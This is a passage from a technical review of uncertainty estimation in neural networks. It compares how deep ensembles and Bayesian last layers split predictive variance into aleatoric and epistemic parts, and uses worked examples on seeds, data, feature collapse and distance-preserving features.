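The seed component was larger than the data component on every task, and the ensemble ranked test examples in almost the same order as the seed component did. Dividing the ensemble's slope by the sum of both components roughly shows how much of the whole bootstrap estimate an ensemble captures: 88 per cent on CIFAR-10, 71 on ImageNet, 64 on AG News and 51 on ISIC, the smallest dataset.

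The pattern held in two checks. With the classical bootstrap, which omits some examples from each dataset, the data component rose to 0.24 times the seed component on CIFAR-10 and 0.47 times on AG News, and fell slightly to 0.61 times on ISIC. With only 5 per cent of CIFAR-10, the data component was 0.21 times the seed component, and the rank correlation fell from 0.94 to 0.79.

Jain and Bates also prove that the ratio of the bootstrap estimate to the Bayesian mutual information goes to one as the training set grows. They present this as theoretical support for deep ensembles, but the theorem assumes a correctly specified model with identifiable parameters, and it assumes that each refit finds the maximum-likelihood parameters. Under those conditions, all seeds would reach essentially the same solution, and the seed component would be negligible next to the data component. The opposite happened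 in the experiments, so they lie outside the conditions of the theorem. The theorem instead supports the data component, which deep ensembles leave out. Even without the theorem, the experiments show how much of the variation between retrained networks comes from seeds and how much comes from data.

### Twenty datasets and ten seeds

To find how much variance an ensemble misses, Jiménez and colleagues compare it with a reference distribution, the predictions of networks trained with different seeds and on different datasets. For a synthetic problem, where they can generate unlimited data, they train ten networks on each of 20 datasets. Conditioned on the dataset, the law of total variance splits the variance of the predictions into the average variance between seeds and the variance of the mean prediction between datasets. An ordinary ensemble trains on one dataset, so its estimate omits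 the second part however many members it has.

With 100 training examples, the reference variance averaged 0.041 over the test inputs and the ten-member ensemble's variance averaged 0.007. With 500 examples, the averages were 0.013 and 0.004. The variance due to training data, which the ensemble omits, is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Jiménez and colleagues report that seeds contribute more variance than data at almost every input, yet the ensemble captured less than a third of the reference variance.

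Their second test gives a clearer comparison. From 1.2 million New York taxi journeys they formed 100 separate subsets of about 12,000 each, and trained five networks on each subset to predict the logarithm of a journey's duration. The reported differences between the methods imply the following averages:

| Source of variance | Taxi data |
|---|---|
| Seeds, within a dataset | 0.0096 |
| Datasets | 0.0033 |
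| Total | 0.0129 |
| Deep ensemble's estimate | 0.0083 |

The ensemble's estimate is 86 per cent of the seed component and 64 per cent of the total. An average over only five networks still varies with the seeds, so unless Jiménez and colleagues corrected for this, some of the 0.0033 data component is also seed variance. They also trained an ensemble's members on different bootstrap samples, which should have recovered part of the data component, but the estimate was 0.0082, no higher than the ordinary ensemble's.

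The two papers' findings therefore agree. Seeds account for about three quarters of the variance in the taxi experiment and for 60 to 90 per cent of the bootstrap estimate in the four classification tasks. Jain and Bates stress that an ensemble captures the larger component, while Jiménez and colleagues stress that it omits the smaller one. The omission is serious when data are scarce, as the skin-lesion task suggests, and when the prediction is the ensemble's average.

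To see why the average matters, let $v_s$ be the variance due to seeds and $v_d$ the variance due to the dataset. The averaged prediction of $M$ members has variance

$$v_d+\frac{v_s}{M}.$$

Adding members to an ensemble reduces only the seed term. Jain and Bates suggest that a larger ensemble may reduce uncertainty more than additional data would, which is reasonable advice for a single network's error. But if the variances on AG News are in roughly the same ratio as the mutual informations, then $v_d$ is $0.37v_s$, and averaging five members reduces the seed component to $0.20v_s$. The data component, which the ensemble cannot measure, is then almost twice the seed component. On CIFAR-10, where the ratio is 0.11, seeds would still contribute more than data.

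### Bias in the ensemble's noise estimate

Neither component includes bias, the error that remains after averaging over datasets and seeds. In the synthetic problem of Jiménez and colleagues, the ensemble's predictions deviated from the true mean by an average of 0.147 with 100 training examples. The square of this deviation is 0.022, about three times the between-member variance of 0.007. With 500 examples, the deviation was 0.100, and its square was still more than twice the between-member variance.

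Much of this error is counted as aleatoric uncertainty. The ensemble's estimated noise differed from the true noise by 0.235 on average with 100 training examples and by 0.122 with 500. The difference was largest where the mean was most biased. The networks continued to overestimate the noise where the true curve oscillates quickly, even as the training set grew.

The discrepancy was smaller on the taxi data. Jiménez and colleagues had to estimate the true noise there, using five networks trained on all 1.2 million journeys. An ensemble trained on 1 per cent of the data gave an average noise variance of 0.1222, only 0.0004 above that estimate, though they report a larger difference where predictions were less accurate. This comparison can reveal only errors that more data would remove, because any bias the full-data networks share is already in their noise estimate.

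### When every member learns the same hedge

Young proves two theorems about training to completion. In the first, disagreement vanishes but the uncertainty remains. The example is the noisy two-region problem, where a hidden bit affects only the labels at an input missing from the training data, and the mutual information stays at 0.368 nats however large the dataset is.

Here the networks train on many simulated problems, each with its own hidden bit, rather than on one such dataset. They are trained to minimize log loss on the label at the excluded input. Because they have no information about the bit, a 50–50 forecast minimizes their expected loss. As training continues, every member approaches this forecast regardless of its seed, so the ensemble's mutual information approaches zero.

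Young trained ensembles of eight small networks and repeated the experiment ten times. Mutual information fell from 0.231 nats early in training to 0.00035 at the end. A set of posterior samples would contain forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 in equal numbers, giving the correct mutual information of 0.368 nats. The average forecast is the same in both cases, so the collapsed ensemble is perfectly calibrated even though its split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is wrong.

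An ordinary deep ensemble does not closely match this setting, because it trains on one dataset and its loss does not depend on its predictions for inputs outside that dataset. The theorem applies more directly to networks that train on many tasks and then adapt to a new one from a few examples. There, each member's forecast already includes uncertainty about the new task, and retraining with another seed does not reveal that uncertainty as disagreement between members.

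### When initial weights survive training

Young's second theorem concerns linear models with more weights than training examples. For example, suppose a model predicts $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ and has a single training example with inputs (1, 0) and label 3. Gradient descent moves $w_1$ to 3 but never changes $w_2$, because $w_2$ doesn't affect the prediction for that example. For a query at (1, 1), each ensemble member therefore predicts 3 plus its own initial value of $w_2$. If the initial weights have variance $\alpha^2$, so do the predictions.

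A Bayesian analyst with a Gaussian prior of variance $\tau^2$ on each weight would also be certain that $w_1$ is 3 and would have learned nothing about $w_2$. The posterior variance of the prediction is therefore $\tau^2$. In general, let $P$ be the projection onto the directions in weight space that the training inputs leave untouched. For a query $x$,

$$\text{ensemble variance}=\alpha^2\lVert Px\rVert^2,\qquad\text{posterior variance}=\tau^2\lVert Px\rVert^2 .$$

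The ensemble's variance is wrong by a factor of $(\alpha/\tau)^2$, which can be large or small depending on how the designer chooses the initial weights. Young checked the formula with ensembles of 256 linear models, each with 60 weights and 20 training examples. The measured variance matched the formula with a median error of 1.9 per cent.

Young concludes that disagreement tracks the training procedure and not the epistemic term, which is right for the scale of the variance. But the factor $(\alpha/\tau)^2$ is the same for every query, so the ensemble and this posterior rank inputs by variance in the same order, and both variances are zero wherever the training data determine the prediction. An engineer could therefore use the ensemble to choose which inputs to investigate first without trusting the size of any one variance.

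The formula also shows that members trained from different seeds are exact posterior samples if their initial weights come from the prior, so that $\alpha=\tau$. Young credits this idea to Ian Osband and co-workers, whose 2018 method draws the initial weights from a prior and anchors training to them. Designers of ordinary ensembles do neither, and choose the initial scale to make training work.

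Young considers this second setting the closer of the two to a deep ensemble trained once on one dataset, but the theorem still assumes noiseless labels, fixed features, and training to a perfect fit with no penalty on large weights. The lack of a penalty matters a good deal because even a small one would give the linear model a unique best solution. Members trained to convergence would all reach that solution and stop disagreeing. Deep networks have many solutions even with a penalty, and their features depend on the seed, so their disagreement need not follow either formula. In Young's view, practical ensembles fall between the two limits.

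### Less disagreement in wider networks

Disagreement also depends on the width of the networks. In *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, Kirsch (2025) trained ensembles of ten networks to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, and varied the width of the hidden layers by a factor of 128. Accuracy stayed between 98.0 and 98.7 per cent. The mean mutual information on the digits fell from 0.040 in the narrowest networks to 0.010 in the widest. On Fashion-MNIST, which contains pictures of clothing that were not in the training data, it fell from 0.228 to 0.110.

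This did not make the mutual information less useful for detecting the clothing. The probability that a picture of clothing scored higher than a digit rose slightly, from 82.4 to 84.8 per cent. The pattern may not hold on harder images. Kirsch was reproducing earlier experiments by Mohammed Fellaji and Frédéric Pennerath, who found that detection on CIFAR-10 became much worse as the networks grew. Even where detection holds up, an alarm threshold chosen for a narrow network would miss many unfamiliar inputs if applied to a wide one.

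The estimated mutual information fell to a quarter of its original value with almost no change in accuracy, so at least one of the two estimates is far from the correct value. Nobody knows the correct value for these images, so the experiment cannot establish that wide networks underestimate epistemic uncertainty.

Kirsch proposes that a wide network acts as an ensemble internally by averaging over many units. Averages of larger groups differ less. If the variance across single networks is $v$, the variance across averages of $k$ networks is $v/k$. Kirsch confirmed this by dividing 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 into groups. As the groups grew, the disagreement between their averages shrank and became slightly less useful for detecting images from another dataset.

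Kirsch looked for such an ensemble inside a single wide digit classifier by switching off different weights to extract ten smaller networks. Their mean mutual information on images of clothing was 0.086, compared with 0.114 for ten separately trained networks of the full width. But the extraction procedure rewarded the ten for being different, so some of their disagreement comes from the procedure. Kirsch presents the explanation as a hypothesis and accepts that other mechanisms could produce the same results.

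One supporting argument conflicts with Young's second theorem. Kirsch states that infinitely wide networks converge to the same function from any initial weights. In the theory that Kirsch cites, such a network trains like a linear model with fixed features. Young's formula then implies that part of the initial function remains after training wherever the training data do not determine the prediction. Infinitely wide ensemble members would therefore agree everywhere only if their initial outputs were negligible or a penalty removed them.

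Ensemble members can also disagree little for reasons other than size. Graph neural networks make predictions about connected items, such as sensors on a road network, by combining information from neighbouring items. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) finds that separately trained members converge to very similar functions. In classification, the mutual information rarely exceeded 10 per cent of its maximum. When the inputs shifted away from the training data and errors grew, the members still agreed, and the ensemble improved the log loss by less than 3 per cent. On one dataset, a Gaussian process with much more epistemic uncertainty achieved a better log loss, so the ensemble's disagreement was too small there.

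## The split in a Bayesian last layer

A Bayesian last layer needs only one trained network, because it obtains the between-model variance from an exact formula instead of from retraining.

### Linear regression on learned features

With $\phi(x)$ for the features of input $x$ and $w$ for the final-layer weights, the regression model is

$$Y=w^\top\phi(x)+\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise with variance $s^2$. The prior gives each weight an independent Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Stack the features of the training inputs as the rows of a matrix $\Phi$, and the outcomes in a vector $y$. The logarithm of prior times likelihood is, up to a constant,

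$$-\tfrac12\,w^\top w-\tfrac{1}{2s^2}\lVert y-\Phi w\rVert^2 .$$

The log posterior is quadratic in $w$, so the posterior is Gaussian. The second-order terms are $-\tfrac12 w^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi/s^2+I)w$, and the matrix in parentheses is the inverse of the posterior covariance $V$.

With $w$ fixed, the outcome has mean $w^\top\phi(x)$ and variance $s^2$. Using $w$ as the conditioning variable in the law of total variance therefore gives

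$$\operatorname{Var}(Y\mid x,D)=\underbrace{s^2}_{\text{within-model}}+\underbrace{\phi(x)^\top\Big(\frac{\Phi^\top\Phi}{s^2}+I\Big)^{-1}\phi(x)}_{\text{between-model}} .$$

Ober and Rasmussen (2019), in *Benchmarking the Neural Linear Model for Regression*, give the same derivation for a prior of any variance.

Suppose a network has two features, the noise variance is 1, and all 99 training inputs have features (1, 0). Then $V$ is diagonal, with entries 1/100 and 1. The between-model variance is 0.01 for another input with features (1, 0), and 1 for an input with features (0, 1), because the data contain no information about the second weight. It is 9 for features (0, 3), since the variance grows with the square of the features.

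The outcomes $y$ do not appear in $V$. If the features and the noise variance stay fixed, a new training example at $x'$ lowers the between-model variance at $x$ by

$$\frac{\big(\phi(x)^\top V\phi(x')\big)^2}{s^2+\phi(x')^\top V\phi(x')},$$

whatever its outcome. One example with features (0, 1) would lower the variance there from 1 to 0.5. For the car that had passed eight braking tests, a failure raised the between-model variance, but no outcome can do that here. If the outcomes scatter more than expected, an analyst who re-estimates the noise will raise $s^2$, and most of the surprise will count as aleatoric.

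The within-model variance is also the same for every input, so any difference in predictive variance between inputs counts as epistemic. *CLAPS* (2025) instead lets the noise depend on the input and gives noisier training examples less weight in the posterior.

### Three ways to train the model

In the simplest variant, an engineer trains an ordinary network, discards its final-layer weights and runs the regression on the remaining features, which stay frozen. Ober and Rasmussen also tried choosing the features that maximise the marginal likelihood. Because a network has so many earlier weights, this tends to overfit and push the noise variance towards zero. They countered this by penalising large weights or giving the noise variance a prior.

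*Laplace Redux* (Daxberger, Kristiadi et al., 2021) describes the last-layer Laplace approximation, which centers a Gaussian on the trained final-layer weights. Its covariance is the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Engineers can add it to a pretrained network. For regression with Gaussian noise, the Hessian with respect to $w$ is exactly $\Phi^\top\Phi/s^2+I$, so the Laplace approximation gives the same posterior as regression on frozen features if the last layer has reached its optimum under the same prior.

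In a variational last layer, Harrison and colleagues train the features, the noise variance and a Gaussian distribution for $w$ together. If that Gaussian has mean $\bar w$ and covariance $S$, training maximises the average over the $n$ examples of

$$\log \mathcal N\big(y_i;\ \bar w^\top\phi(x_i),\ s^2\big)-\frac{\phi(x_i)^\top S\,\phi(x_i)}{2s^2},$$

minus $1/n$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the Gaussian from the prior, and with penalties on the other parameters. This is a lower bound on the log marginal likelihood per example, apart from the penalties. Setting its derivative with respect to $S$ to zero gives $S^{-1}=\Phi^\top\Phi/s^2+I$, the same formula again.

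For regression, then, the variants can differ in their features and noise estimate, but not in how they compute the posterior once those are fixed. Joint training changes the features because the second term of the objective rewards features that make the between-model variance small at the training inputs, and no term rewards a large variance elsewhere.

Harrison and colleagues compared joint training with frozen features on image classifiers. They measured how well each detected unfamiliar images by AUROC, the probability that an unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty score than a familiar one, which is 0.5 for guessing. For a network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs and shown house numbers, the AUROC was 0.969 with joint training and 0.943 with frozen features. For a network trained on the related CIFAR-100 dataset and shown CIFAR-10, joint training was slightly worse, at 0.791 against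 0.804. They scored uncertainty by the highest class probability, which mixes both kinds of uncertainty, so the results do not test the split between them.

### Classification

In a binary classifier, $w^\top\phi(x)$ is the logit, which the logistic function turns into a probability. The posterior on $w$ is no longer exactly Gaussian, and even with a Gaussian approximation the average probability has no exact formula. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, use the probit approximation, which divides the mean logit by

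$$\sqrt{1+\tfrac{\pi}{8}\,\phi(x)^\top V\phi(x)}$$

before applying the logistic function. A logit of 3 alone gives a probability of 0.95. If its posterior variance is 8, the probability falls to 0.81. The approximation never moves a forecast across one half, so it does not change which class the network prefers.

However, it gives only the averaged forecast, and computing the split requires the individual forecasts. If the mean logit is zero, the averaged probability is one half for any posterior variance. All the entropy is within-model when the variance is zero, but at a variance of 100 most candidates give one class or the other a probability near one, and mutual information makes up about four fifths of the entropy.

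An engineer can recover the split by sampling final-layer weights, which takes little computation because the network computes the features only once. Daxberger and colleagues describe another option, the Laplace bridge, which approximates the distribution of the class probabilities with a Dirichlet distribution, the extension of the Beta distribution to several categories.

With more than two classes, Harrison and colleagues keep a full covariance matrix for each class's weights but ignore covariances between the weights of different classes. They also offer a second classifier that models the features of each class as a Gaussian cloud with an uncertain centre and applies Bayes' rule. It can flag an input whose features are improbable under every class, but the density of the features appears in neither the entropy split nor the variance split.

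### The missing term

The earlier layers are also unknown. Let $\theta$ stand for their weights together with the noise variance, and let $m_\theta(x)$ be the mean prediction after averaging over $w$ with $\theta$ fixed. Applying the nested law with $\theta$ as the outer unknown and $w$ as the inner one gives

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y\mid x,D)=\underbrace{\mathbb E\big[s_\theta^2\mid D\big]}_{\text{noise}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E\big[\phi_\theta(x)^\top V_\theta\,\phi_\theta(x)\mid D\big]}_{\text{last-layer variance}}+\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}\big(m_\theta(x)\mid D\big)}_{\text{feature variance}} .$$

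A Bayesian last layer puts all the probability for the earlier weights $\theta$ on the one setting $\hat\theta$ that training found. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) writes the last-layer Laplace approximation as a point mass on the earlier weights multiplied by a Gaussian on the last-layer weights. The method therefore evaluates the noise and the last-layer variance at $\hat\theta$ instead of averaging them over $\theta$, and the feature variance is zero.

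It is tempting to conclude that the method must underestimate the uncertainty, because a variance that cannot be negative is missing. But a term evaluated at one setting can be larger than its average. Suppose two settings of the earlier layers are equally probable:

| | Noise | Last-layer variance | Mean prediction | Reported total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting A | 4 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Setting B | 4 | 1 | 12 | 5 |

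The full variance is 4 + 3.5 + 1 = 8.5, where the 1 is the variance of the two means. The method gives 5 if training ends at setting B, which is too low, and 10 if it ends at setting A, which is too high. At setting A, the between-model part is 6, which also exceeds the correct value of 4.5.

If $\hat\theta$ were a random draw from the posterior, the reported variance would on average fall short by exactly the feature variance. In the example, the reported variance averages 7.5, 1 less than 8.5. But training searches for weights that fit well, so this average may not describe deployed networks. *Richer Bayesian Last Layers with Subsampled NTK Features* (2026) argues that last layers underestimate epistemic uncertainty. In *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?*, Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2026) find that last layers perform about as well as a linear approximation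 to the whole network, and the law of total variance is consistent with both claims.

A more flexible posterior for $w$ does not restore the feature variance. Villecroze and colleagues replaced the Gaussian on the last layer with a learned distribution that can take many shapes, but kept a single set of weights for the earlier layers. They used the variance of the class probabilities to tell CIFAR-10 photographs from house numbers, and the new method and last-layer Laplace both had an AUROC of 0.94. When the two datasets were swapped, the new method scored 0.86 and last-layer Laplace 0.92.

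Restoring it requires more than one setting of $\theta$. Harrison and colleagues describe a version that samples the earlier weights from an approximate posterior. Training several networks from different random seeds and giving each a Bayesian last layer also produces all three terms, but $\theta$ then varies with the seed instead of being sampled from a posterior.

### A distinction the features lose

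Missing feature variance is only one way in which fixed features can mislead. The features may also omit information that the input contains. Suppose a camera shows whether the road is wet, but the engineer uses frozen features from a network that learned to recognise vehicles, and these features do not distinguish wet roads from dry ones. Let the stopping distance in feet be

$$Y=g(x)+2z+\varepsilon,$$

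where the features predict $g(x)$ perfectly well, $z$ is +1 on a wet road and −1 on a dry one with equal chance, and $\varepsilon$ has variance 1.

Without $z$, the best prediction is $g(x)$. The term $2z$ has a variance of 4 and looks like noise, so with more data the estimated noise variance approaches 4 + 1 = 5. Take the simplest case, in which every stop is at the same speed and the network has a single feature that always equals 1. After 1,000 stops, the between-model variance is

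$$\frac{1}{1000/5+1}\approx0.005.$$

The method would label 99.9 per cent of the variance aleatoric. If the features included $z$, the regression would estimate the weight on $z$ from the same 1,000 stops. The noise estimate would be about 1 and the between-model variance about 0.002. Including $z$ would therefore remove four of the five units of supposedly irreducible variance without new recordings.

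In general, when a model is misspecified, its noise estimate absorbs errors in the mean in this way. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues, 2026) counts such errors as epistemic uncertainty. It adds to the posterior variance a "deployment gap", the squared distance between the deployed prediction and the mean of a correctly specified posterior. With plenty of data, that gap is 4 in this example. Wizgall and colleagues tested 17 methods on 13 datasets with real inputs and simulated outcomes, for which they could compute the correct posterior. Most methods' epistemic estimates followed the posterior variance more closely than the total that includes the gap, and so missed the predictor's bias.

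The wrong label matters when many cases share the same value of $z$. For the average stopping distance of a hundred cars on wet roads, the method would give a variance of about 5/100 + 0.005 = 0.055, or a standard deviation of about 0.23 feet, but the actual average would be 2 feet longer than predicted.

A feature can also carry the distinction in a form that the last layer cannot use. *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (2026) fitted linear predictors of the noise variance to the features of networks trained to predict only the mean. These predictors did worse with the last layer's features than with those of the best intermediate layer. A small nonlinear network fitted to the last layer's features closed the gap completely on ten of 13 prediction targets and partly on one, so the information was still there, but not in linear form. On the other two targets the gap remained, which suggests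 that the last layer had lost the information. Either problem would affect a Bayesian last layer, because it is linear in its features. *Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions* (2026) similarly objects that a variational last-layer classifier can express uncertainty only around boundaries that are linear in the learned features.

An engineer can look for a lost distinction by fitting a second model to predict the errors on held-out data from the raw input or an earlier layer. In the road example, the errors would average +2 feet on wet roads and −2 feet on dry ones, so a model given the road surface would predict part of the supposed noise.

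### When an ensemble would notice

Each member of a deep ensemble learns its own features, so members may differ in whether they keep $z$. Suppose two of five networks keep it and three do not. On a wet road, the two predict $g(x)+2$ with a variance of 1, and the three predict $g(x)$ with a variance of 5. The within-model variance is then 3.4 and the between-model variance is 0.96, compared with 5 and nearly 0 for a network that has lost $z$. The two groups' noise estimates also differ by a factor of five, but averaging hides this.

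The ensemble's between-model variance depends here on how many members happened to keep $z$, so it doesn't measure any obviously useful quantity. But a value near 1 after a lot of data would at least prompt an engineer to ask why the networks disagree.

If all five members lose $z$, the ensemble reports the same 5 and nearly 0 as the single network. This would certainly happen if they shared the frozen features. Gillis and Trappenberg describe ensembles that need less computation because the members share the whole network up to the last layer. If the shared layers lose $z$, every member does. Separately trained members can also all lose $z$ if the architecture or the penalty on large weights prevents them from learning the distinction, just as Jiménez and colleagues' networks all failed to fit the same rapid oscillations. If the camera image does not show the road surface at all, no choice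 of features can recover $z$, and the engineer needs another sensor.

When $z$ varies in the training data and the network trains from scratch, training strongly favors features that keep $z$, because using it reduces the squared error from 5 to 1. If $z$ never varies, keeping it doesn't reduce the training error. Suppose all 1,000 recorded stops are on dry roads. The network can ignore the road surface and learn to predict $g(x)-2$ with a noise variance of 1. On a wet road, the car needs 4 feet more than predicted on average, so the expected squared error is $4^2 + 1 = 17$. If the features are the same for wet and dry roads, the method reports a variance of 1.001 for both.

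The between-model variance would be higher on a wet road if the features distinguished wet roads from dry ones. With the two features 1 and $z$, the dry stops determine the difference between the two weights but provide no information about their sum. The between-model variance is then 0.001 on a dry road and 2 on a wet one.

### Unfamiliar inputs with familiar features

*On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) studies this failure, called "feature collapse", in which a network maps unfamiliar inputs to the same features as its training data. Two inputs with identical features receive the same predictive distribution, within-model variance and between-model variance, whatever the posterior on the final-layer weights.

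If all the features are zero, the between-model variance is exactly zero, lower than at any training input with nonzero features. This can happen in a ReLU network if every unit in the last hidden layer outputs zero for an unfamiliar image. Many networks include a constant feature, so that one of the weights acts as an intercept. If all the other features are zero, the between-model variance is the posterior variance of the intercept, which is small after many training examples. In a binary classifier without an intercept, zero features make the logit zero for every choice of weights, so the forecast is 50–50 and the mutual information is zero, as for a coin known to be fair.

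Large features have the opposite effect. Multiplying an input by a growing factor eventually makes the confidence of an ordinary ReLU classifier approach 1. Kristiadi and colleagues prove that a Gaussian posterior on the last layer prevents this in the binary case, under the probit approximation. The mean logit and its standard deviation grow together, and the limiting confidence cannot exceed the logistic function of

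$$\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\sqrt{\pi\lambda_{\min}/8}},$$

where $\mu$ is the posterior mean of the weights and $\lambda_{\min}$ is their smallest posterior variance in any direction. If $\mu$ has length 1, the bound is 0.83 when $\lambda_{\min}$ is 1, but it is within about one ten-millionth of 1 when $\lambda_{\min}$ is 0.01. More data shrink $\lambda_{\min}$, so the guarantee weakens as the training set grows. It also concerns inputs scaled far beyond the training data, and a photograph of a wet road is not an extreme version of a photograph of a dry one.

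Even without collapse, a model with a fixed number of features can lose its between-model variance far from the training data. Once the training inputs cover every direction in feature space, further data shrink the whole matrix $V$ towards zero, so the variance vanishes for every input. Van Amersfoort and colleagues show this with a model that uses a fixed set of random features in its output layer. In a region without training data, its error bars were wide after 1,000 examples. After a million examples, still with none from that region, they were as narrow there as elsewhere.

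In Young's two-region example, the mutual information stayed at its original value because the two candidates remained equally probable. A Bayesian last layer can have the reverse problem. Because it assumes that one set of weights applies everywhere, it excludes such candidates in advance, and its epistemic uncertainty can then shrink in regions where it has no data.

### Why ordinary training does not prevent collapse

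The usual training losses measure predictions at the training inputs, where many sets of features can predict equally well. *Uncertainty-Aware (UNA) Bases for Deep Bayesian Regression using Multi-Headed Auxiliary Networks* (Thakur, Lorsung and colleagues, 2020) examines three ways of training the features: with a penalty on large weights, without one, and by maximising the marginal likelihood.

A penalty on the weights discourages variety among the candidates, because features that would let them diverge in a gap between training inputs require larger weights without improving the fit. Without a penalty, variety depends on the random starting weights, and in their experiments training rarely produced enough of it. Maximising the marginal likelihood did not reliably help either, and without a penalty it has another fault in ReLU networks. Doubling the features while halving the final-layer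 weights leaves every prediction unchanged but makes the weights more probable under the fixed prior, so training can raise the score indefinitely by scaling up the features.

Van Amersfoort and colleagues identify a more direct pressure in models that place a Gaussian process on top of learned features. A Bayesian last layer is such a model, with $\phi(x)^\top\phi(x')$ as the prior covariance between the function's values at two inputs. The training objective penalises the log determinant of the outcomes' covariance matrix. For two inputs with unit prior variance, correlation $\rho$ and noise variance 0.1, that determinant is $1.1^2-\rho^2$, which is 1.21 if the features are unrelated and 0.21 if they are identical. Fitting different outcomes counteracts this pressure, but where the outcomes don't require different features, the objective favours giving both inputs the same ones.

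Van Amersfoort and colleagues trained two such models on CIFAR-10 and tested whether their uncertainty could identify pictures of house numbers. With an unconstrained network, one model had an AUROC of 0.498, no better than guessing, although it classified 93.6 per cent of the CIFAR-10 images correctly. With a network constrained to preserve distances, its AUROC rose to 0.959, and the other model's rose from 0.876 to 0.958. The two networks also had different architectures, so the constraint may not account for the whole improvement. Still, the first model's result with the unconstrained network shows that an accurate classifier can fail completely to recognise unfamiliar images.

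Ober and Rasmussen tested last-layer models on regression datasets that Andrew Foong and co-workers designed with gaps in the training inputs. Models trained with an ordinary weight penalty failed badly on some datasets. The best results came from a model with a prior on the noise variance and carefully tuned settings. Ober and Rasmussen therefore considered last layers less prone to this failure than some approximations that cover every layer. Thakur and colleagues object that the test used log-likelihood, which does not measure whether a model is more uncertain where data are scarce. In one of their examples, two models had nearly the same log-likelihood, but only one had wider error bars in the gap. The objection is sound, because a narrow error bar scores well if the prediction in the gap happens to be right, even though the training data provided no evidence for it.

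### Features that preserve distances

One remedy is to prevent the network from moving different inputs too close together. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, state the requirement as a bound on both sides:

$$K_L\,d(x,x')\le d\big(\phi(x),\phi(x')\big)\le K_U\,d(x,x'),$$

where each $d$ is a distance, and $K_L$ and $K_U$ are positive constants. The lower bound prevents collapse, while the upper bound stops small changes in the input from causing large changes in the features.

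A common way to satisfy both bounds is to use residual blocks, each of which adds a correction $h(x)$ to its input $x$. Spectral normalisation rescales the weights so that the correction changes by at most $\alpha$ times the change in the input. If $\alpha$ is below 1, the correction cannot fully cancel the difference between two inputs, and the distance between them after the block is at least $1-\alpha$ times the distance before it. These factors multiply across blocks, so the guarantee weakens with depth. *Developing Distance-Aware Physics-Constrained Probabilistic Frameworks for Industrial Prognostics* (2025) gives the bounds for a whole network. For ten blocks with $\alpha=0.5$, they are $0.5^{10}\approx0.001$ and $1.5^{10}\approx58$, so inputs one unit apart may end up only a thousandth of a unit apart.

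Some methods assume the lower bound holds without enforcing it. *Architecture-agnostic Lipschitz-constant Bayesian header and its application to resolve semantically proximal classification* (2026) adds a Bayesian output stage to a pretrained image network, enforces only the upper bound, and assumes that pretraining has prevented collapse. The upper bound alone cannot prevent collapse, because a network that gives every input the same features also satisfies it. *Efficient Analytic Uncertainty Quantification for Multi-Modal Regression* (2026) appends the raw input to the features, which is a simple alternative to spectral normalisation. Different inputs then always have different features, and those features are at least as far apart as before.

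Preserving distances is still not enough for a linear last layer. Take a single input $x$ and use 1 and $x$ as the features, which keeps every distance intact. Suppose there are 50 training examples at −3, 50 at +3 and none between, with a noise variance of 1. The between-model variance is

$$\frac{1}{101}+\frac{x^2}{901},$$

which is 0.020 at the training inputs and 0.010 at zero, in the middle of the gap. The model is most confident where it has no data, because a straight line that is well determined at both ends is even better determined between them.

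For this reason, methods that preserve distances usually replace the linear output layer with a Gaussian process whose covariance falls as the distance between features grows. One of them, the spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process, was one of the two methods that came closest to the correct uncertainty in the benchmark of Wizgall and colleagues. However, it approximates the process with a fixed number of random features, and it is the model whose error bars shrank in the empty region after a million examples. Van Amersfoort and colleagues instead summarise the training data with a small set of representative points, which preserves the process's uncertainty far from the data.

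Mukhoti and colleagues drop the posterior. They fit a Gaussian to the features of each class and treat low density as a sign of epistemic uncertainty. Where the density is high, they use the entropy of the network's predictive distribution to measure aleatoric uncertainty. In their test with ambiguous handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, the densities separated the digits from the clothing only when the network had residual connections and spectral normalisation. The two scores come from separate calculations and do not add up to a total, so the law of total variance does not justify calling them epistemic and aleatoric.

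Choosing a distance is also difficult. Spectral normalisation preserves the ordinary distance between lists of pixel values, but a change of lighting can alter every pixel without affecting how a car stops, while a thin film of ice that does affect it may alter very few. Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021) raise this problem for complicated inputs in general in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*. They tested several single-network methods on increasingly corrupted images and on driving scenes. The methods detected unfamiliar data well, but their uncertainty was a poor guide to how often their predictions were wrong. For some, the strength of the constraint also had little relation to performance.

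### Training features for what they might be needed for

Another remedy, from Thakur and colleagues, changes the training objective by attaching several extra linear predictors to the same features. Each must fit the training data, but the objective also rewards them for extrapolating differently where data are scarce. The features must therefore be varied enough to support these different extrapolations, and the Bayesian regression then uses the same features. On synthetic and real datasets, the resulting models identified regions with little data, which ordinary last-layer training struggled to do. In Bayesian optimisation, where a model's uncertainty guides the choice of the next experiment, they performed only about as well as existing methods.

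Postels and colleagues also review objectives that make the features retain information about the input. One adds a second output that must reconstruct the input from the features. Another, contrastive learning, trains the network to tell individual examples apart. An invertible network, in which each layer's input can be recovered from its output, loses no information before the final stage. These approaches require no choice of distance, and any of them might keep information about the road surface in the features even if every training stop were on a dry road.

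None of them determines how large the between-model variance should be. In the example with features 1 and $z$, the variance of 2 on a wet road came entirely from the unit prior, because the data contained no wet stops. A prior variance of 4 would have given 8 and fitted the dry stops almost equally well. Similarly, the disagreement that Thakur and colleagues build into the features depends on how strongly the designer rewards it. A large between-model variance can therefore indicate that the road is unlike those in the training data, but it doesn't measure how many extra feet the car will need to stop.

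## Does leaving out the earlier layers change the uncertainty?

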